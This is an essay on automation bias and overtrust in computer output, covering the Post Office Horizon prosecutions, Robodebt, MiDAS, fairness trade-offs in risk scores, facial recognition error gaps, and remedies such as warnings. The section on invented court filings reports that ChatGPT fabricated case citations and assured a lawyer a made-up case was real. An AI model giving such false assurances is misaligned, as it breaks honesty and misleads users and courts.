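The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, counted less, the Post Office usually demanded the difference. It could also bring criminal prosecutions without going through the police or public prosecutors.

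One fault in the Horizon software could create a false debt. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash when the screen froze. Each further press of "enter" recorded the transfer again, until Horizon had counted it four times. The accounts then showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, a shortfall of £24,000.

More than 550 people, most of them subpostmasters, sued the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that its original version was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

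By then, many subpostmasters had served their sentences. The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. Scottish Legal News' *At least 13 suicides linked to Post Office Horizon scandal* reports that more than 10,000 people are seeking redress and that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

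Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers asked for more data about Horizon and argued that she could not have a fair trial without it, but the court let the trial continue. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Evidence to the later public inquiry showed that the Post Office's lawyers had received a report about a Horizon bug days before the trial, and that the defence never received it. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

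Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to trace such faults. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting, often hoping to avoid prison, because they had signed accounts they knew didn't match their cash. In those cases, no court tested whether the money was missing.

### The English presumption and attempts to change it

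Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales could use a computer record only if they met section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which required proof that the computer had been "operating properly" or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. The Post Office had argued for the change, in part because a prosecution could fail on a technical requirement.

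Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. The accused only has to show that the computer may have been faulty, and then whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it was working. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that showing even a possible fault usually takes evidence that people can't get without access to the system.

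The government asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. Peers then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a February 2026 amendment that would have restored section 69. A redrafted version in March would have abolished the presumption and required court rules that gave people a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence. The Conservative front bench said the need for abolition was "now clear".

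The main objection to changing the burden of proof is that it could hold up prosecutions, because almost all criminal cases rely partly on computer evidence. The government made this argument in 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, replied that if such evidence is so common, it is all the more important that people can challenge it.

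In March, peers described the government's own plan as a change to the Criminal Procedure Rules that would leave the presumption in place. Kidron asked how someone could use the new process without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. A minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to reach a "logical conclusion", according to Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*. But in September 2026 the ministry's web page for the 2025 consultation still showed no outcome, and the presumption appears to remain in force.

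Bringing back section 69 might not be enough. Before Horizon, some branches used accounting software called Capture, and forensic investigators have found a "reasonable likelihood" that it caused false shortfalls. Flinders's *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* describes the case of Patricia Owen, who was convicted in 1998, when section 69 was still law, of stealing £6,000. If Capture caused her shortfall, the old rule did not protect her, perhaps because a prosecutor could satisfy it with a witness who believed the software worked.

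Proper disclosure might have prevented many of the Horizon convictions without any change to the presumption. If Misra's lawyers had received the bug report, they could have used it to argue that the prosecution must prove Horizon reliable. This is a good reason to strengthen disclosure. But disclosure depends on the accuser to search for evidence against its own case and hand it over, and the accuser has less reason to search when the presumption is in its favour.

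AI may soon do part of that search. In Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process*, the Home Office describes plans for police to use AI to sort and summarise digital material, with national use by 2027. Some fraud cases contain more than four million documents, so software could find material that no officer would have time to read. But if the software fails to flag a bug report, the defence may never learn it exists.

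Any reform also has to define computer evidence. The Ministry of Justice proposes to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or an automated fraud alert, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It would also exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor signal. That exclusion is easier to justify by the large number of driving cases than by the distinction between generating and recording.

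### Robodebt and MiDAS

Benefit agencies can put a similar burden on people without going to court. From 2015, Australia's government used the Robodebt scheme to look for overpaid benefits by comparing the income claimants had reported with their tax records. Claimants reported income every fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. If someone did not explain a difference, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income for each fortnight.

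In a simplified example, a benefit pays $600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives $600 a fortnight for the other half. Her tax record shows $26,000, or an average of $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit would have been

$600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $150

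The system therefore calculates that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes $5,850, when she owes nothing. To disprove the debt, she may have to find payslips from several years ago, possibly from an employer that has closed.

Australia's Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in 2023 that the scheme behind these claims was "neither fair nor legal".

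In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a software system it used to accuse people of fraud. When MiDAS found a discrepancy in a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they did not reply in time, the system could record a finding of fraud. The agency could then demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

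The agency later reviewed the fraud findings from the system's first two years.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, that is about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70% of the total. In an earlier review of 22,427 computer-only findings, the agency had overturned 93%. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. Findings that involved staff were wrong less often, but staff may have handled different kinds of case, and 44% is still a very high error rate for accusations of dishonesty.

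Both systems counted a failure to reply as evidence against the person. They did not distinguish someone who had moved house and never saw the letter from someone who had no answer to it. This may have made the results seem more reliable than they were, since agencies heard no objection from many of the people they had wrongly accused.

### Which lessons apply to AI

Horizon, Robodebt and MiDAS were conventional software, not AI systems that learn from data. Horizon kept accounts, and the other two applied rules that people had written. All three show what can happen when an organisation treats a computer's output as proof, demands that other people disprove it and repeats the same fault across thousands of cases, but they don't show how often AI makes mistakes.

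Robodebt also shows that a computer can work properly and still give the wrong answer. It divided by 26 correctly, so nobody could have rebutted its results by finding a bug. The mistake was to assume that people earn the same amount all year, and a presumption about whether the computer was working doesn't deal with that kind of error. In 2020 a group of experts similarly called the English rule unsafe, partly because it "suggests a binary question" of whether a computer is working, the Law Gazette reports.

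AI makes this problem worse because errors are part of its normal operation. A face search can run as designed and return only innocent people. PROBabLE Futures, a group of academics who responded to the government's call for evidence, argue that prosecutors should have to treat these tools' errors as important evidence in favour of the accused. They also want developers and the prosecution to prove that a system is reliable.

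Tracing a single mistake may also be harder with AI. Experts could find Horizon's faults in error logs and transaction records, and anyone can redo the Robodebt calculation with a payslip and a calculator. A model trained on millions of examples may have no faulty rule to point to. But an independent tester can run a model on thousands of cases with known answers and measure how often it fails, which would give a court better evidence than a general assurance that the system works.

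### Belief or convenience

Overtrust seems to explain only part of what happened in these cases. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), found that some senior people at the Post Office knew the original Horizon system had bugs but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Morning Star, *Post Office Horizon scandal*, 2025). People who did this weren't overtrusting the system, because they knew it made errors.

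Other employees may have sincerely trusted Horizon. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* quotes Williams's finding that senior and less senior staff "knew or at the least should have known" that the system could make errors, so some may not have known. The inquiry's first volume deals mainly with human impact and compensation, and it does not settle what each person believed.

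The Robodebt commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be lawful. Ministers expected large savings, and officials had reasons not to pursue the question. People can also come to believe something partly because it is convenient. A manager whose budget depends on recovering debts has little reason to investigate a complaint, and can easily come to see people who complain as dishonest.

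Judges and jurors had little to gain from believing Horizon, unlike the Post Office, which had kept evidence of the system's faults from them. They trusted Horizon more than its reliability justified, but their trust may have been reasonable given what they had heard. Better training about automation bias might have led them to ask more questions, but it would have done less to change the behaviour of the Post Office, which already knew about the faults.

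### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers have also relied on false information that AI itself produced. The best-known early case is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers filed a document citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. In June 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, in part because they had made misleading statements to the court.

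Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of such cases. It held 2,334 on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The database therefore leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, and it can't show what share of filings contain false citations.

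Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October and counted 1,492 US cases. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Someone without a lawyer may have no access to a legal database and may be less aware that a citation could be false. Lawyers have less excuse, but their cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

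The number of new cases worldwide now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Charlotin largely credits better AI models. Some of the fall may come from delays in recording cases, so the third-quarter figure could still rise. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November but contained only 117 decisions from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters.

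Other evidence suggests that models have improved. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the latest models rarely or never cited nonexistent academic sources. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

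Britain has had fewer known cases. In one, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court, apparently from an AI answer to an internet search, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post that quotes The Guardian. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases. A narrower search of published judgments, reported in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems.

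Courts now expect lawyers to know that AI can introduce errors into legal filings. One US judge fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered him to take a three-hour course and wrote that ignorance "is no longer an excuse", according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge removed a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Vaquill describes a June 2026 ruling in which an appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they corrected the filing.

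Some courts have also changed their rules. UNC Law Library cites a state rule that requires filers to verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a special certificate for AI use but decided against it. Lawyers are already responsible for the contents of filings they sign, so a certificate may add little beyond a reminder to check.

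### Why a false citation is easier to catch than a false risk score

A legal citation is easier to check than most AI outputs because it refers to a public document that exists independently of the AI. The opposing lawyer can search for the case in a few minutes and has a strong reason to, because an invented case discredits the side that cited it.

| False output | What someone needs to check it | Who usually has this |
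|---|---|---|
| An invented court case | A search of a legal database | Both sides' lawyers and the judge |
| A real case with a false summary | The full judgment and time to read it | Both sides' lawyers and the judge |
| A false shortfall in a branch's accounts | Transaction records and error logs | The organisation that runs the system |
| A false risk score | Outcomes for many similar people | Often nobody in the courtroom |

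Even in legal filings, some errors are harder to find than an invented case. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a Delaware lawyer who removed false quotation marks from a document but left the false statements about the law. Checking the case names would not have revealed those statements. If better models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, detected errors could fall faster than total errors.

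A risk score is even harder to challenge, because no single outcome proves it wrong. Suppose a program gives a defendant a 70% chance of reoffending when the true chance is 50%. If the court releases him and he doesn't reoffend, the score could have been right, since three in ten people with an accurate score of 70% don't reoffend. If the court detains him, nobody learns whether he would have reoffended.

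The error shows up only across a group. If ten people with a 70% score go free and five reoffend, that is weak evidence against the program, because an accurate score would produce five or fewer about 15% of the time. If 50 out of 100 reoffend, the score is almost certainly too high. A defendant can't gather those records alone, and few will be available if the court detains most high-scoring people. The thousands of invented citations in Charlotin's database are therefore poor evidence that fabrication is the most common way AI misleads courts, because it is also one of the easiest to detect.

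## How deference passes on unequal errors

It takes results from many people to reveal that a risk score is too high, or that a system makes more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose a program wrongly flags 20% of honest benefit claimants in group A and 10% in group B. If officials accept every flag, honest people in group A are twice as likely to face a false accusation. If officials catch half the wrong flags in each group, the rates fall to 10% and 5%. Fewer people are falsely accused, but the risk in group A is still double. To make the rates equal, officials would have to catch a larger share of the errors about group A, and they have no reason to check those flags more closely unless they know about the difference.

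The harm to each group also depends on where an organisation uses the system. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters, mainly in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff confronted customers over false matches, told some to leave and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators noted higher false positive rates in shops that served mostly Black and Asian communities. The system scanned people in those communities more often and also misidentified them at a higher rate. Poor photographs and badly trained staff added to the problem. The regulators banned the company from using the technology in its shops for five years.

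### Why fairness criteria conflict

A program can treat groups equally by making its flags equally reliable in each group, or by wrongly flagging the same share of innocent people in each. If the groups have different base rates, an imperfect program can't always do both. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows this for programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

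Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 defendants each have reoffending rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups, 70% of the people the program flags go on to reoffend, and the program fails to flag 30% of all who reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Missed | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
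| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

The false positive rate is the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone who does not reoffend. If b is the base rate, c the share of flags that are correct and m the share of reoffenders the program misses, then

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − c)/c × (1 − m)

Here c and m are the same for both groups, so the different base rates account for the whole gap.

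The program could equalise the false positive rates only by making something else unequal. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the people in group B who don't reoffend, it would make 210 wrong flags and 210 correct ones, so a flag would be right half the time in group B but 70% of the time in group A. If it instead lowered group A's false positive rate to 13% and kept 70% of flags correct, it could flag only about 214 people in that group and would miss 70% of those who reoffend.

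In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for programs that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They require the scores to be well calibrated in each group, so that about 40% of people with a 40% score reoffend. If a 60% score counts as 0.6 points, the scores in each group must then add up to the number of people who reoffend, which is 500 in group A and 300 in group B. Suppose reoffenders have an average score of 60% in both groups. In group A, they account for 300 of the 500 points, so the other 500 people share 200 points and average 40%. In group B, they account for 180 of the 300 points, so the other 700 people share 120 points and average about 17%.

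In general, if reoffenders average y and everyone else averages x, calibration requires

x = (1 − y) × b/(1 − b)

If y is the same in both groups, x can be the same only if the base rates are equal or y is 1. If y is 1, x is 0, so the program predicts perfectly.

These results are arithmetic, so they apply equally to a judge who sorts defendants without a computer, and they are no reason to prefer people to software. A particular gap may still be avoidable. If a program does worse for one group because its developers had little data on that group, better data could reduce the errors. The results also don't settle which criterion to give up. Someone who worries most about detaining people who would not have reoffended will care about the false positive rate, while someone who has to act on each flag may care more that flags mean the same thing for everyone.

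The base rates themselves may be wrong. Nobody records every offence, so developers often train such programs on arrest records. If police arrest people in group A more readily for the same behaviour, the records will exaggerate that group's base rate, and some of the flags counted as correct will reflect differences in policing rather than in crime.

### Why belief in neutrality hides the gap

An official who follows up every flag could still miss the difference in the table. Flags are right 70% of the time in both groups, so the program will look equally reliable for each. To see the gap, the official would also have to track the people the program never flagged, then work out what share of all those who did not reoffend it flagged in each group.

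People who think software is neutral are less likely to do that count. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, cite research showing that people tend to see algorithms as objective and impartial. If a colleague wrongly flagged 30% of one ethnic group and 13% of another, a manager might ask about prejudice. The manager may not ask the same about a program, because a program doesn't dislike anyone. But programs often learn from past human decisions and can reproduce any consistent mistakes in them.

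The people a program judges may also think it neutral. Four studies in *For Me or Against Me?* found that people who received an unfavourable decision considered it fairer and accepted it more readily when it came from AI than from a person. That may be sensible for someone who has met many prejudiced officials. It could also mean that fewer people complain, and complaints are one way an organisation learns that its system treats a group badly.

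### Group differences in facial recognition

The conflict between fairness criteria does not justify large differences between groups in facial recognition error rates. Two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and developers could in principle bring false matches close to zero for everyone.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that developers choose to submit. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searches with about 858,000 good-quality photographs against a gallery of about 350,000 people. NIST divides people into eight groups by sex and region of birth, using region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity. Each algorithm has one threshold for everyone, because a system in use usually can't adjust its threshold to the person in the photograph.

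Algorithms differ greatly in how unequal their error rates are. One produced false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for East European women. NIST sets the threshold so that one in 500 searches for East European women who are not in the gallery returns a false match. At 200 times that rate, about two in five such searches for East Asian women would return one. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

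Part of the gap arises because the gallery contained more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, which gave the software more chances to confuse one East Asian woman with another. Adjusting for this would cut the ratio from about 200 to about 60. West African women were the smallest group in the gallery, so the same adjustment raises their ratio. NIST estimates that one algorithm is about 60 times as likely to confuse two West African women as two East European women, while another is about four times as likely.

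Comparing one photograph with another, as at a passport gate, shows a similar pattern. The Federation of American Scientists summarises NIST's data from March 2025 on the ten best-performing algorithms. On average, their false positive rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for East Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The top performer wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among East European men aged 35 to 50 and one in 50 among West African women over 65. Figures for such narrow groups are less certain because the groups contain fewer people. Mislabelled passport photos, which may be more common in some countries, could also create apparent false matches.

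Some developers have narrowed the gaps since 2019, according to NIST, and the algorithm with a threefold difference shows how far this can go. But the Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of leading algorithms and found that while some had become much less biased, others had not improved or had got worse. A buyer can't assume that a newer or more accurate product spreads its errors more equally. Accuracy doesn't seem to require unequal errors, since NIST reported in 2019 that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. The chief scientist of a leading facial recognition company puts the difference between racial groups in practice at about 1.5 times. That would be much smaller than NIST's figures, but it comes from a private conversation with someone who has a commercial interest in the answer.

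A large ratio between groups' false match rates matters little if false matches are extremely rare in every group. But a search of a very large gallery that returns four false matches at one rate would return about 92 at 23 times that rate.

Failures to match two photographs of the same person differ much less between groups than false matches do. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* links these failures mostly to poor images, such as underexposed photographs of people with dark skin. False matches vary between groups even when the photographs are good, and one possible cause is that the training images included too few people from some groups. The blurred security camera images that police often use could widen or narrow the gap between groups, depending on the algorithm.

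A human reviewer may not correct the imbalance. In the presentation *Face Recognition*, NIST scientist Grother (2026) treats the algorithm and the reviewer as a single system in which both make false matches. People find unfamiliar faces hard to compare, and he says software far outperforms them under conditions that include fatigue, lack of training and faces from an unfamiliar demographic group. If a reviewer has seen few faces from a group that was also missing from the software's training images, the review will be weakest where the software makes the most mistakes.

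### When people adopt a system's bias

A system can also introduce a bias that its users didn't have. In a hiring study by Wilson and colleagues (2025), people who worked without AI chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates. When an AI system favoured one race, participants chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models. An employer could therefore test its recruiters, find no bias and still get biased hiring once they started using the system.

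People may keep an AI system's bias after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from grids of dark and light cells. In one version, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light. A supposed AI gave correct advice on 50 of 60 samples but wrong advice on the ten that were 40% dark and 60% light. Participants could see which colour was more common, and those without the AI got only about 6% of these ten samples wrong.

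In an online experiment with 199 people, those who had an AI's help classifying cell samples misclassified 35% of the samples on which its advice was wrong. Everyone then classified more samples without help. People who had used the AI still misclassified 18% of samples of that same type, compared with 5% for people who had never used it. They were also more likely to give the AI's wrong answer for samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a type on which it had never given advice.

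In a further experiment, practising alone first did not protect people. Their error rate on the misleading samples rose from 7% to 37% once they received the AI's advice. Among those who started with the AI, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when they then worked without it. Yet about 81% of the experiment's participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people had either learned a new rule from the AI or needed time to start looking carefully again. The small drop in the last experiment fits the first explanation better. The participants were not doctors, and they classified coloured cells rather than people. They also moved straight from one phase to the next, so the experiments can't show whether the bias would last for weeks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* does cite some evidence from medical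 practice, a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions shifted after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and begun to use them unintentionally.

Bias can pass from people to AI and from AI to people. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot report that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased themselves. They found this across several kinds of task and with a widely used text-to-image program.

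A small human bias could grow, as in this invented example. Suppose recruiters reject 55% of borderline applicants from one group, and a developer trains a program to predict their decisions. If nothing else distinguishes these applicants, the program will match the recruiters' decisions most often by rejecting all of them. Recruiters who consult it may then reject 70%, and their decisions become the training data for the next version. The loop would weaken if recruiters often overruled the program, or if the developer trained it on how well people did the job rather than on who got hired.

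### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers who always defer to a system pass on its bias without adding their own, but reviewers who defer selectively can create a disparity even when the system errs equally often for both groups. Suppose a program wrongly flags 10% of honest people in each group. If officials catch a tenth of the wrong flags in group A and half of those in group B, the final rates are 9% for group A and 5% for group B. A more accurate program would lower both rates, but the imbalance would remain.

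Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this "selective adherence" in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made a decision after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which is evidence against a special deference to machines. In an experiment with 904 people, participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

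The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants. They suggest that a recent scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits had made these officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but the evidence for selective adherence still comes from the general public, not from officials. An employer or agency could find out which problem it has by testing reviewers with advice biased in each direction. Reviewers who simply defer will follow both kinds, while selective ones will resist advice that goes against the stereotype.

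### The same rejection everywhere

When several institutions use the same program, its mistakes fall on the same people each time. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants from group A and 10% from group B. The table shows how many qualified people all five would reject.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Each employer makes separate mistakes | 1 in 3,125 | 1 in 100,000 |
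| All five use the same program and follow it | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 |

In both rows, a qualified person from group A gets an average of one wrong rejection in five applications. When the employers make separate mistakes, almost everyone gets at least one offer. When they share a program, four in five people get five offers and the fifth gets none. Five rejections also look like five independent opinions, so the applicant and anyone advising them may conclude that they aren't good enough. And since nobody hires these people, no employer sees that they could have done the job.

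Real cases fall between the two rows, because employers set different thresholds and some overrule the program. Human mistakes are not fully independent either, since five managers who share a prejudice may all reject the same person. A fault in one program is easier to correct than the opinions of five managers, but only if someone tests the program and can change it.

Buying from different suppliers may not make AI systems' mistakes independent. For example, all the language models tested for *BiasLab* favoured using AI in hiring. This was a view on policy, not a choice between candidates, but it shows that separate products can share a preference.

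### Who is left with the errors

If the reviewer misses an error, usually only the person it harms is left to catch it. Appealing takes time, money and an understanding of what went wrong, and the person appealing may bear the burden of proof. Some people never learn there is anything to appeal, like the Michigan claimants whose questionnaires went to accounts they no longer used.

Suppose a program makes 100 wrong decisions about well-off people and 100 about poor people, and reviewers miss 80 in each group. If half of the 80 well-off people appeal and three quarters of them win, 50 errors remain. If only a tenth of the poor people appeal, with the same success rate, 74 remain. The program and the reviewers treated both groups alike, but poor people are left with almost 50% more uncorrected errors. If the program also made more mistakes about poor people, the two differences would multiply.

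Appeals would also mislead the agency about its program's errors. The agency would see 30 successful appeals from well-off people and six from poor people. If it used those figures to measure errors, it would conclude that the program made a fifth as many errors for poor people as for well-off people.

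## What reduces overtrust and the harm it does

An organisation can try to change what people believe about an AI system, how they check its output, or what happens when they miss an error. Warnings and training aim to change beliefs. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice is meant to improve checking. A rule that police need evidence besides an AI match before an arrest limits the consequences of a missed error. It can protect an innocent person even if the detective trusts the match completely.

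### Reminding people that AI makes mistakes

The easiest remedy to add is a one-sentence on-screen warning that the AI can make mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, using the task from their earlier research, in which people diagnose an invented disease from dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of sample, which made up ten of the 60. Participants then classified more samples without advice. The table shows how often they misclassified the type the AI got wrong.

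| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors with the AI's advice | Errors afterwards, without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | None about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
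| 3 | General warning, but no AI advice at any stage | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing an AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy. The "20% wrong" group did make fewer errors on average than the "80% correct" group, but the difference could be due to chance. The general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" nearly halved errors in the second experiment but made little difference in the third, where people who read it still made eight times as many errors as those without AI advice.

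The warning may have done more to stop people from copying the AI's mistakes later. In the third experiment, people who had read it did not do reliably worse than people who had never had AI advice, while those who had not read it did. But the difference between the two groups with AI advice, 15% against 24%, was also too uncertain to rule out chance.

Knowing how often a system fails does not seem to be enough to prevent overtrust. In the first experiment, people who read nothing about accuracy followed more of the AI's wrong advice than either of the other two groups, even though they later gave the most accurate estimate of how often it had been wrong. They estimated 22%, the other groups estimated 27% and 35%, and the true figure was 17%.

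### Telling people that they are responsible

Organisations often remind staff that the final decision is theirs. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested such reminders on 93 people, mostly students, who used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles. One group read that similar systems can make errors. Another read that EU data protection law required them to check the assessments, that they were responsible for the choice and that they would have to explain their reasoning.

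The software recorded participants' clicks and the time they spent on each page. People who had read about errors checked the dashboard more than a control group did, but people who had read about responsibility did not. Yet the responsibility group agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked it because they felt responsible. An employer relying on staff's own accounts would have thought the message about responsibility had worked.

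People who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, although careful people may be better at both. In *The application of AI in digital HRM*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues found a similar link between searching applicants' information and choosing well. Neither stressing responsibility nor explaining AI's shortcomings changed that link, but this doesn't show whether either message made people search more.

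Responsibility did help in a flight simulation that Kupfer and colleagues cite. People who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance checked the automation more and made better decisions. Participants in the hiring study expected only to explain their reasoning, which someone can do after a quick look at the rankings. This might be why the results differed, but the two studies also used different tasks.

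### Disclosing a model's limits

Users can't tell from a general warning when a model is likely to fail. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested more specific information on 418 UK adults. Participants rated 15 AI predictions about whether a mark on the skin was melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a map of the parts of the image that had influenced that score, and a reliability score measuring how closely the image resembled the model's training data.

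Before they started, some participants saw no examples, while others saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. A final group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same skin could greatly change the prediction.

Learning about this weakness did not lower trust. The final group rated its trust in the predictions at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for people who saw no examples. Honesty about a limitation may make a system seem more trustworthy, but the amount of information could also explain the result. People who saw both kinds of example without the warning averaged about 71, which was not reliably different from either group.

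Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because nobody told them which predictions were right. The set of cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between their trust and the AI's performance, while the introductory information explained only about 3%. But the sets explained only 6% of the variation in trust itself, so the gap may have varied mainly because the AI did better on some sets than on others, while people trusted it about the same amount. Ventura and colleagues suggest instead that people noticed how good the predictions were.

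### Practising with real failures

People can learn more from a system's mistakes if they find out about them. Kupfer and colleagues describe experiments on simulated process control in which, after using a system that sometimes failed, trainees checked it more than people who had not seen it fail. In a flight simulation, people who learned what automation bias is and why to verify the system did better than those who were only prompted to verify it.

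Seeing an AI fail early does not always reduce overtrust. Beck and colleagues found that starting with three wrong figures did not help people catch later errors. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed less of its advice, but they note that a bad first impression can put people off a useful system.

A good exercise would therefore include successes as well as failures, and the failures would resemble those that staff usually miss. Practice with typing errors would do little for the reviewers in Beck and colleagues' study, who already caught most of them but missed most errors that required knowledge of the rules to spot.

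### Why explanations often fail

Explanations don't always stop people from following an AI's wrong advice. An official who sees that a program refused a loan for bad reasons should be able to overrule it, but may still accept the refusal. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, review experiments in which people followed wrong advice that came with an explanation. They argue that studying every explanation takes too much effort, so people form a general opinion of the AI's competence and rely on that. Just seeing an explanation can improve this opinion, even if its content should have raised doubts.

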